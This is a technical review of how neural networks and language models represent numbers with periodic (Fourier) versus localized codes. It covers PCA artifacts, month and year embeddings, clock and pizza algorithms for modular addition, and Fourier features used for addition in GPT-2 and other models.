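The same 12 values also have a residue code, with one module of period 3 and another of period 4. Each value activates one of three units in the first module and one of four in the second, again at strength 0.71. Two different values have similarity 0.5 if they share a remainder in one module, and 0 if they share neither.

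This similarity matrix is also circulant, so PCA again gives sines and cosines. The two cases differ in which waves are present and in the shape of the kernel.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at this difference, localized code | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity at this difference, periods 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalue for this many cycles, localized code | 2 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
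| Eigenvalue for this many cycles, periods 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The eigenvalues of the localized code decline smoothly as frequency increases. The residue code has power at three cycles (period 4), four cycles (period 3) and six cycles (a harmonic of period 4), but none at one, two or five. Its kernel returns to half its full height at every multiple of 3 or 4, whereas the largest ripple in the squeezed localized code is 15 per cent of the peak.

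The list of eigenvalues is the power spectrum that researchers compute with the discrete Fourier transform. On a ring, the squared length of F(ν) at ν = k/N equals λₖ exactly, so the eigenvalues show how much power a localized code has at period 10. If the values 0 to 99 are joined into a ring, the bump units from the first example of a localized code, with response exp(−(n − i)²/8), have power 0.28 at nine cycles, 0.21 at ten (period 10) and 0.15 at eleven, relative to the constant pattern. The code has a fair amount of power at period 10 but no spike there, because the power falls smoothly from nine cycles to eleven.

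Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted number representations with a linear component and circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the circles have equal weight and the linear component is left out, 37 has a similarity of 0.28 to 38, −0.01 to 42 and 0.95 to 47. A single-bump code could not make 37 more similar to 47 than to 38, however much it was compressed.

### Axes, kernel and spectrum

The choice of axes is a matter of description, while the kernel and its spectrum are properties of the representation. Rotating the whole set of activity vectors changes every coordinate, and may turn bumps into waves, but leaves every dot product unchanged. Localized tuning goes with a kernel that has a single peak, perhaps with ringing, and a spectrum that declines smoothly. A periodic code goes with high kernel peaks at regular intervals and isolated spikes in the spectrum.

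Kriegeskorte and Wei show that narrow bumps make the curve of activity patterns bend more sharply, so it takes more dimensions to hold most of the variance. Narrow bumps therefore have a wide spectrum. If each of the 12 units responded to exactly one value, all 12 eigenvalues would be 1, and PCA could not rank one wave above another.

In a transformer, later layers read the residual stream through matrices, so no set of axes in the stream is special in advance. But an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so it matters there whether a neuron's own curve is a bump or a wave.

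A layer can also change the kernel by amplifying some directions and suppressing others. In the localized 12-value code, the two waves with four cycles have an eigenvalue of 0.5. A matrix that kept only the plane spanned by these waves would give the next layer a code that repeats exactly every three values. The kernel therefore describes which components are prominent in a representation, but later computations can still use the weaker ones.

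### Waves that PCA finds in smooth data

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before language model researchers did. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in principal components although the data contain no oscillation. Signals that are smooth in time or space can produce them, as can copies of one signal shifted by different amounts. Dyer and Kording note that many different datasets share the same slow waves, so the waves are poor evidence about what generated the data.

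The cause is the same as on the ring. The correlation between two pixels in a photograph depends mostly on how far apart they are, and *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains why this makes the principal components of image patches look like sinusoids. Unlike a ring, a patch has edges, so the match is exact only in the limit of large patches. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same from every lattice site.

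A simple case in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has localized responses and nothing else. Every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t) with its own strength aᵢ, and recording the neurons in separate sessions shifts each response by a small time τᵢ. Then

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ·z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢτᵢ·z′(t)

One component would describe the whole population if there were no shifts. The shifts make PCA add a component shaped like the slope of the bump, which goes up and then down, and larger shifts bring in the next derivative. Together, these components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though each neuron fired in a single burst.

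Rotations in a PCA plot have the same weakness. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) took recordings in which the activity traced curved, rotating paths through the first few principal components, and shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron. This destroyed any condition-specific relation between neurons, but the rotations remained, so they could not have depended on such relations.

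Even a random walk has principal components that look like sine waves. Plotting two of them against each other produces a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracks networks through training with such plots and warns that a turning point in them may mean nothing. It treats the turning points as real only because the networks' loss on unfamiliar data changed in step with them.

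Phantom oscillations leave a recognisable pattern. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance, as in the localized 12-value code. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) checked for this pattern in a network trained on nuclear physics data. The first two components of the network's embeddings for proton numbers separated odd numbers from even ones. Alternating between odd and even is the highest frequency possible on the whole numbers, so it would have come last if the components had only reflected smoothness. This is good reason to think that the network had learned something about parity.

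### When one matrix can slide the curve

A matrix M that maps the vector for n to the vector for n + 1, for every n, can help a network add 1 to a number or check whether one count is slightly below another. Over an open range, such a matrix always exists if the vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as values, because a linear map can send independent vectors anywhere. The requirement is harder to meet when many values share few dimensions.

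The squeezed 12-value code meets this condition. The matrix that shifts it by one place leaves the constant coordinate unchanged and rotates the one-cycle plane by 30° and the two-cycle plane by 60°. These are two of the rotations that make up the one-place shift on the full ring. Gurnee and colleagues prove that, for any circulant similarity matrix, the shift maps each plane of waves to itself. Discarding some planes therefore doesn't change how the others rotate, so a matrix can still shift the squeezed code by one place.

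An arbitrary curve in five dimensions has no such matrix. Any six vectors there are linearly dependent, so if the first five are independent, the sixth is a fixed mixture of them:

v₆ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + c₄v₄ + c₅v₅

If M moves every vector one place along, applying it to both sides gives

v₇ = c₁v₂ + c₂v₃ + c₃v₄ + c₄v₅ + c₅v₆

The same five coefficients must work at every position around the ring. The first five points and their successors fully determine M, and on a curve with a different shape, M will map the remaining points off the curve.

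On a closed ring, twelve steps must return every vector to its start, so the slide must consist of rotations, like the linear updates in models of grid cells. The curve must then be a set of Fourier components, up to stretching. A stretched curve such as an ellipse also has a linear slide, even though the similarity between neighbours varies with position. A kernel that depends only on differences therefore guarantees a slide on a ring, but a slide can exist without such a kernel.

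Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curves from their simulation of attracting and repelling points do not in general have a linear slide, even though they ring in much the same way. Ripples in a heatmap therefore do not show whether the network can shift the value with one matrix. Nor does a slide imply several isolated periods, since the squeezed localized code has a slide without them.

### Months and years in text

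Why should similarity in a language model depend only on differences in the first place? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the text. They begin with word embeddings, which give every word one vector based on the words that appear near it. For a pair of words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them in the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The quantity

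Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that models such as word2vec learn, to a good approximation, the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size.

In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The part of M that covers the months is therefore close to circulant, and the circle in the embeddings follows. Karkada and colleagues found that the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. If the ring runs from −1 to 1 and the kernel has width σ, the wave with n cycles has the amplitude

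aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn

for a large number of points. The variance is the square of this, so at higher frequencies it drops about fourfold each time the frequency doubles. The two slowest waves form the circle. The next ones bend it into the saddle shape that researchers have compared to a Pringle.

This Fourier geometry counts as localized by the spectrum test, because every frequency is present, the low ones dominate, and no period shorter than the year stands out. A network whose units each responded to one season could have exactly the same kernel.

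Historical years do not wrap around, so the simple circulant argument fails. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately for the exponential kernel. The components are still sinusoidal, but they need not complete a whole number of cycles, and each frequency appears as either a sine or a cosine, not both. The curve is an open loop with ripples. Shifting a sine wave requires the cosine of the same frequency, so in a few dimensions a linear map can only approximately shift points along the curve.

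The predicted Lissajous curves appeared in embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they slightly break the symmetry. The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from a curved representation. A weighted sum of a few waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the fit. A successful probe therefore does not show that the model stores years along a line.

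Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of M to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in the right order on a circle. The order came from how the months co-occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not. When thousands of words carry the same seasonal signal, zeroing the 144 month-to-month entries hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

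The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers, so the evidence for language models is a match in shape. In Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, the months formed a similar circle and the years a similar open loop. The similarity matrix for the years also had bright stripes away from the diagonal, because years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors. These peaks in similarity recur at a fixed interval, so they are a real periodic component on top of the smooth one. Their source is fairly mundane, though. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues took each vector at the final token, which is the year's last digit.

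They suggest that the same reasoning may apply to grid cells, whose firing looks like a few overlapping waves. But a smooth kernel alone would favour the longest periods that fit the space, so an account of grid modules also has to explain why much shorter periods dominate.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from shifts around a ring to any finite group of transformations, and to smooth groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embedding consists of the group's basic patterns, called the matrix elements of its irreducible representations. For shifts around a ring, these are sines and cosines.

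A corpus of 17 million words was enough to produce the known circle of months. A kernel that depended only on the interval between two months explained 87 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

Their second case uses 371 chorales by Bach and the 24 major and minor triads. The symmetries are transposition, which moves a chord up or down, and inversion, which mirrors it and exchanges major with minor. Averaging the co-occurrence matrix over both explained 82.2 per cent of its variation with 19 free parameters. Averaging over transposition alone explained 83.0 per cent with 26, so adding inversion removed seven parameters and lowered the variation explained by only 0.8 percentage points. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords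 explained nearly as much. In the leading plane, the major and minor chords lay on interleaved circles in the order of the circle of fifths, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction.

The chords also show that a spectrum depends on how the values are ordered. In piano-key order, the leading plane completes five cycles over the 12 major chords, turning 150° per semitone, which would count as an isolated fast wave. A fifth is seven semitones, so a step of a fifth turns the plane by 1,050°, which is equivalent to 30° backwards. The same chords listed by fifths therefore give a single slow cycle. Whether a representation is periodic or localized depends on the quantity used to order the values, which here is either pitch or harmonic closeness.

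For the sphere, Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model. The waves on a sphere are spherical harmonics, which come in groups of increasing detail. The first four components belonged mainly to the coarsest group and the next four mainly to the second, an order found in five of the seven models examined. When aligned with the objects' true positions in the sky, the coarsest group reached a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. Grouping pairs of objects by the angle between them explained only about half the variation in their similarity, so the fit was far from complete.

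The evidence that text produces this sphere is weaker. Four guides to the night sky, totalling 131,000 words, gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for a shuffled baseline. Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 astronomy books because their statistics already correlated with positions in the sky, a selection that favours a high similarity. They estimate that matching the language model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

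### Waves the network may not compute with

Symmetric statistics can give a model Fourier geometry before any task requires it, so finding the geometry does not show what the model does with it. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, examined this question in a model small enough to analyze in detail. The model had one attention layer and learned to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000, with over 99.9 per cent accuracy.

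The learned vectors formed a curve. Their component along one direction, which held 70 per cent of the variance, grew almost steadily with the number. The rest curved around that direction in a pattern roughly consistent with depending only on differences between numbers. To separate the roles of the straight and curved parts, Hindupur and colleagues replaced one part of a number's vector with the corresponding part from a larger number. Replacing the straight part made the model keep selecting that position for longer, as if it held the larger number, in 40 per cent of the cases where this effect could show. It changed the number the model output in under 1 per cent of cases. Replacing the curved part changed the output number in 92 per cent of cases and the selection in under 3 per cent.

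The model thus compared numbers mainly along the line and used the curved part to tell them apart. A linear probe trained to predict the number was almost perfectly accurate, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to the line that controlled the comparison. The task did not require a curve, since Hindupur and colleagues prove that a straight line that misses the origin would also allow both comparison and readout. They could not explain where the approximate symmetry of the curved part came from, since the training numbers were drawn independently and uniformly.

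## Periodic codes in transformers trained on modular addition

The clearest case of a network that computes with periodic components is a small transformer trained on modular addition, because researchers have traced its calculation from input to output. The task is to find a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, the answer to 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that a transformer learns to do this by rotation.

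Their main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produced a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through this data, it had memorized the training pairs but still failed on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking.

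### From two numbers to one angle

The network placed each number n on several circles, at the angle 2πkn/113, with a different whole number k for each circle. The circles that mattered had k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so their periods, 113/k, were about 8.07, 3.23, 2.76, 2.69 and 2.17. Because 113 is prime, each of the 113 numbers has its own point on every one of these circles, so any one of them is enough to determine n. The period-10 circle gives only the last digit.

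Write wₖ for 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of wₖa and wₖb. The attention and MLP layers then combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following the same formulas that shift a Fourier component by a fixed step. For the cosine:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

Adding a fixed step needs only a fixed rotation matrix, but here the step b is an input, so the network has to multiply two varying quantities, which a linear layer cannot do. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the vectors it copies by attention weights, and both depend on the input. In this network, the weight on the token a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads formed products this way, one at k = 35 and one at k = 52. The other two had opposite waves in their weights, which cancelled, so together they passed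 on the original cosines and sines. The products for k = 14, 41 and 42 therefore presumably came from the MLP.

The last step is linear. For each possible answer c, the output weights contain the constants cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc), and

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))·cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))·sin(wₖc)

Adding up the frequencies gives

logit(c) ∝ Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the five values of k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer.

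### Five waves that add up to one peak

For 50 + 80, the right answer is 17. With equal weights on the five frequencies, the scores of some candidates are:

| Candidate c | Distance from 17 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 or 18 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 or 19 | 2 | 0.01 | −0.73 | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
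| 9 or 25 | 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the runners-up. At k = 14, the candidates 9 and 25 score 0.998, only 0.0015 less than the correct answer, 17. Adding the wave at k = 35, which is near its lowest point at 9 and 25, removes those false peaks. False peaks remain at a distance of 16 from the correct answer, and k = 52 reduces them. With all five waves, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.59. This gap of 2.41 is more than 1,500 times as large as the gap with one frequency.

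Softmax then exaggerates the gap. If the network multiplies all the sums by 7, the right answer gets about 20 million times the probability of either runner-up. The output unit for 17 is active when a + b leaves the remainder 17 and nearly inactive otherwise. Its activity plotted against a + b mod 113 has the shape of a place cell's tuning curve, although every wave that feeds it repeats at least once every nine numbers. A localized output can therefore come from an entirely periodic computation.

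Adding more frequencies would flatten the false peaks. With all 56 (k = 1 to 56), the sum is 56 at the right answer and −0.5 at every other answer. A code with one unit per value has this flat spectrum, with equal weight on every frequency. Five waves approximate it only roughly, but that is enough to give the right answer the largest of the 113 scores. The trained network did not weight its frequencies quite equally, and the strongest contributed about 1.6 times as much as the weakest.

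### Evidence from ablations

Fu and colleagues show that inferring modular structure from a Fourier spectrum is unreliable, and they list the study by Nanda and colleagues among those that did so. The objection is less serious because Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss. A network that guessed uniformly would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
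|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions of MLP activity, a cosine and a sine per key frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably. The table of cosines suggests that this happens because the right answer's lead over other candidates shrinks. Without k = 52, the right answer scores 4 and the candidates 16 away score 3.24, so the lead falls from 2.41 to at most 0.76. Removing any one of the other frequencies did no harm, and removing all of them at once improved the network, probably because they held remnants of memorization.

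The 433 neurons are those, out of 512, for which a formula in a single frequency explained at least 85 per cent of the variance. The five-cosine sum explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above that of guessing.

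Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to track the network during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The network was already shifting from memorization to the periodic algorithm. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly only later, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorized solution. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the network did not grok.

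*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a later explanation, in which memorizing and generalizing circuits compete and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when trained further on too little data.

The periodic code also appears in other transformers, and in MLPs and recurrent networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that for p = 97, five frequencies, including the constant, held 98.5 per cent of the power in a transformer's embeddings. The share in two MLPs was about 75 per cent. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similarly sparse spectrum in recurrent networks.

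### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, since it adds angles in the way that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They found that a similar network can reach the answer without multiplying the two inputs. In this variant, the pizza, the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors:

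(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. If the disc is sliced like a pizza, each line runs through a pair of opposite slices.

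The network still has to find the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on, and it has to double the angle, which is only half of w(a + b). Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one for each sign. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, which is a weakness of the method. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Using several circles helps because a pair nearly opposite on one is usually closer together on another.

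Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, so its attention layer could not multiply the inputs.

| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry is high if nudging the embedding of a changes a logit in the same way as nudging the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm has this symmetry because it uses only the vector sum of the embeddings, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of a nudge to a depends on b. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the logit of the right answer depends almost entirely on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance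 in the logits from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

As Zhong and colleagues blended more constant attention into standard attention, the networks changed fairly sharply from clock to pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of standard attention to learn the clock. Some networks had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and no more than 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The test for circularity was strict, and a network could also fail it because a principal component mixed two frequencies. Still, these figures suggest that clean circles are not inevitable, even for this task.

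Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into two algorithms. They examined the input to each MLP neuron before the ReLU. It was close to a plain sum of two waves:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the activity for all pairs of inputs fills a flat disc, as the pizza's vector sums do. If they are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock should produce a circle at this point in the network. But in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two principal components explained over 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases in the two kinds of transformer had nearly the same distribution. A torus appeared only in MLPs that received the two embeddings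 side by side instead of added.

This is good evidence that the standard transformer has not finished adding the angles when its MLP begins, which fits the observation that only two of the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network formed products. But the differences in gradients and logits that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, so the two kinds of network may still process the disc differently. Under either account, the embeddings consist of a few circles and the logits of cosines in a + b − c, and the dispute is about the steps in between.

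### Why each neuron has one frequency

A network could also solve the task with neurons that mix many frequencies. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training avoids such solutions. Their explanation uses the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, for the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. With very weak regularization, the networks with the lowest regularized loss have the largest margin for a given total size of the weights.

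They studied a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input. For inputs a and b, a neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the logit of c, where u, v and w are lists of weights. They proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, every active neuron has the form

u(a) = λcos(θᵤ + 2πka/p), v(b) = λcos(θᵥ + 2πkb/p), w(c) = λcos(θ_w + 2πkc/p)

with a single k and with θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces their product, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying this by the output wave gives a term in a + b − c, and the condition on the phases makes them cancel, so the term peaks at the right answer. Neurons with the same frequency and different phases can cancel the unwanted terms.

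A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j)

where the hats denote Fourier transforms and j runs over the nonzero frequencies. The constraint on the weights limits the total squared size of the three transforms. Suppose a neuron splits its power equally between two frequencies. Each amplitude falls by a factor of √2, so each triple product falls by a factor of 2√2, and the two products together come to only 71 per cent of what one frequency would give. Concentrating on one frequency is therefore the best use of the weights.

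The theorem also implies that the network as a whole uses every frequency, which agrees with the sum of 56 cosines that leaves all wrong answers equally low. Trained transformers use only a handful. The proof covers squaring neurons, inputs without a learned embedding, and an unusual measure of weight size (the cube root of the summed cubes of the neurons' norms). When Morwani and colleagues trained networks of this type, nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the share was around 90 per cent. The theorem therefore explains single-frequency neurons better than it explains how many frequencies a transformer learns.

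It also leaves open which frequency a particular neuron ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a lottery within each neuron. The random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and they determine which one comes to dominate during training.

### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes all these networks as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to serve as periods, so this description replaces exact residue classes with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the circles.

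The k = 14 circle in Nanda and colleagues' network has a period of 8.07, so adding 8 to a number moves it by only 3.2°. The nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. Like 17, they all leave remainder 1 when divided by 8. A ReLU neuron tuned to this part of the circle responds to all five numbers, and more weakly to numbers further round. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer is near the centre of its group on every circle.

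McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough for modulus n. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, the bound requires 12 frequencies for a 50% chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead of half the maximum score (δ = 0.5). The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, given equal weights, produce a lead of 0.48. Either the bound is loose or training tends to produce good combinations. In experiments with moduli of very different sizes, the number of learned frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus. One-layer MLPs without a learned embedding used all the frequencies, as in the margin theorem. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced them to a few, for reasons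 McCracken and colleagues do not know.

The strongest support for their description comes from the composite modulus 66, for which all the architectures learned frequencies that divide 66 more often than other frequencies. But many networks learned just one such frequency, alongside others that matched no exact residue class, and the neurons for both behaved alike. The description is also broad enough to cover the clock, the pizza and almost any other sum over a few frequencies. Extra periods in a residue code extend the range of values, but when the modulus is prime, extra circles only make the answer stand out more clearly.

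### Sparse autoencoders on modular arithmetic

No preprint seems to describe an SAE trained on the standard a + b mod p network, so it is unknown whether the latents would follow whole waves, tile the circles or fire for particular sums. The closest experiment, in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), uses a different task. The transformer receives a sequence of 32 tokens in which special markers flag certain values, and it has to add the flagged values mod 8 or mod 16 and ignore the rest.

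Xu trained SAEs with several hundred latents on the transformer's intermediate activations. Typically three to five latents correlated strongly with the number of markers or their positions. Setting these latents to zero hardly affected accuracy, except early in training, when the model still performed badly. Xu concludes that the addition itself is spread over a low-dimensional structure that the SAE does not isolate.

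The ablations support only part of this conclusion. They show that a few latents tracking the markers are not essential to the addition. Xu selected these latents for their relation to the markers, not to the values or the running total, and did not plot any latent's activation against those quantities. The remaining hundreds of latents could include some that each covered one stretch of a circle of values, and this test would not have detected them.

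## Periodic number codes in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models represent numbers with strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10, and at least some of them use these components to add. This is more surprising than finding circular representations in a network trained on addition mod 113, because ordinary sums don't wrap around as modular sums do, and most of the text that a language model learns from contains no arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu et al., 2024) gave an early account.

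### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 per cent of new problems correctly. They then applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one.

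They applied the same matrix to what each attention and MLP layer adds to the stream, which gave a score for every possible answer. They then took the Fourier transform of these scores over the answers. The strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Period 2.5 is a harmonic of period 5, with two cycles every five numbers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most layers favoured numbers near 108. The sum of just the five largest waves in the final scores peaked at 108.

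The long-period waves cannot place that peak precisely on their own. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.01% lower at 107, whereas a wave of period 2 falls from its maximum to its minimum over the same step. The long-period waves therefore only have to place the peak in the right range, and the short-period waves determine its position within that range.

To test this division, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the long periods or the short ones out of the layers' outputs, with the boundary at about 10.4, and measured accuracy.

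| Periods removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (10.4 and below) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

In this model, the long periods matter mainly in the MLPs and the short ones mainly in attention. The MLPs must also supply some of the short periods, since removing the short periods from both kinds of layer does much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

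When the long periods were removed from the MLPs, GPT-2-XL's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When the short periods were removed from attention, the errors were smaller than 6, so the model lost only fine detail. In the damage test that Burak and colleagues proposed for rats, this second result is the sign of a nested code.

Pretraining supplied the short periods. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, had no spikes at short periods, and often missed by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but they also contain the rough size of each number, so this experiment does not isolate the contribution of the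 periodic part.

Models not fine-tuned for addition made similar errors. Ninety-three per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations Zhou and colleagues could not inspect. The errors alone are weak evidence for a periodic code, because a model that added column by column and failed to carry would also make them.

### A helix fitted to three models

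Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of models that had not been fine-tuned for addition. Of the 10,000 problems a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They hypothesized that the vector on the token for a is h(a) = C·B(a), where C is a matrix and B(a) lists the nine terms of the helix: a, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

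To find C for a given layer, they used PCA to compress the vectors for all values of a to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the 100 × 9 matrix that best mapped B(a) to the compressed vectors, and reversed the PCA to turn this matrix into C. One of the nine columns has no effect because it multiplies sin(2πa/2), which is zero for every whole number a.

The periods are nested like decimal digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is itself a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

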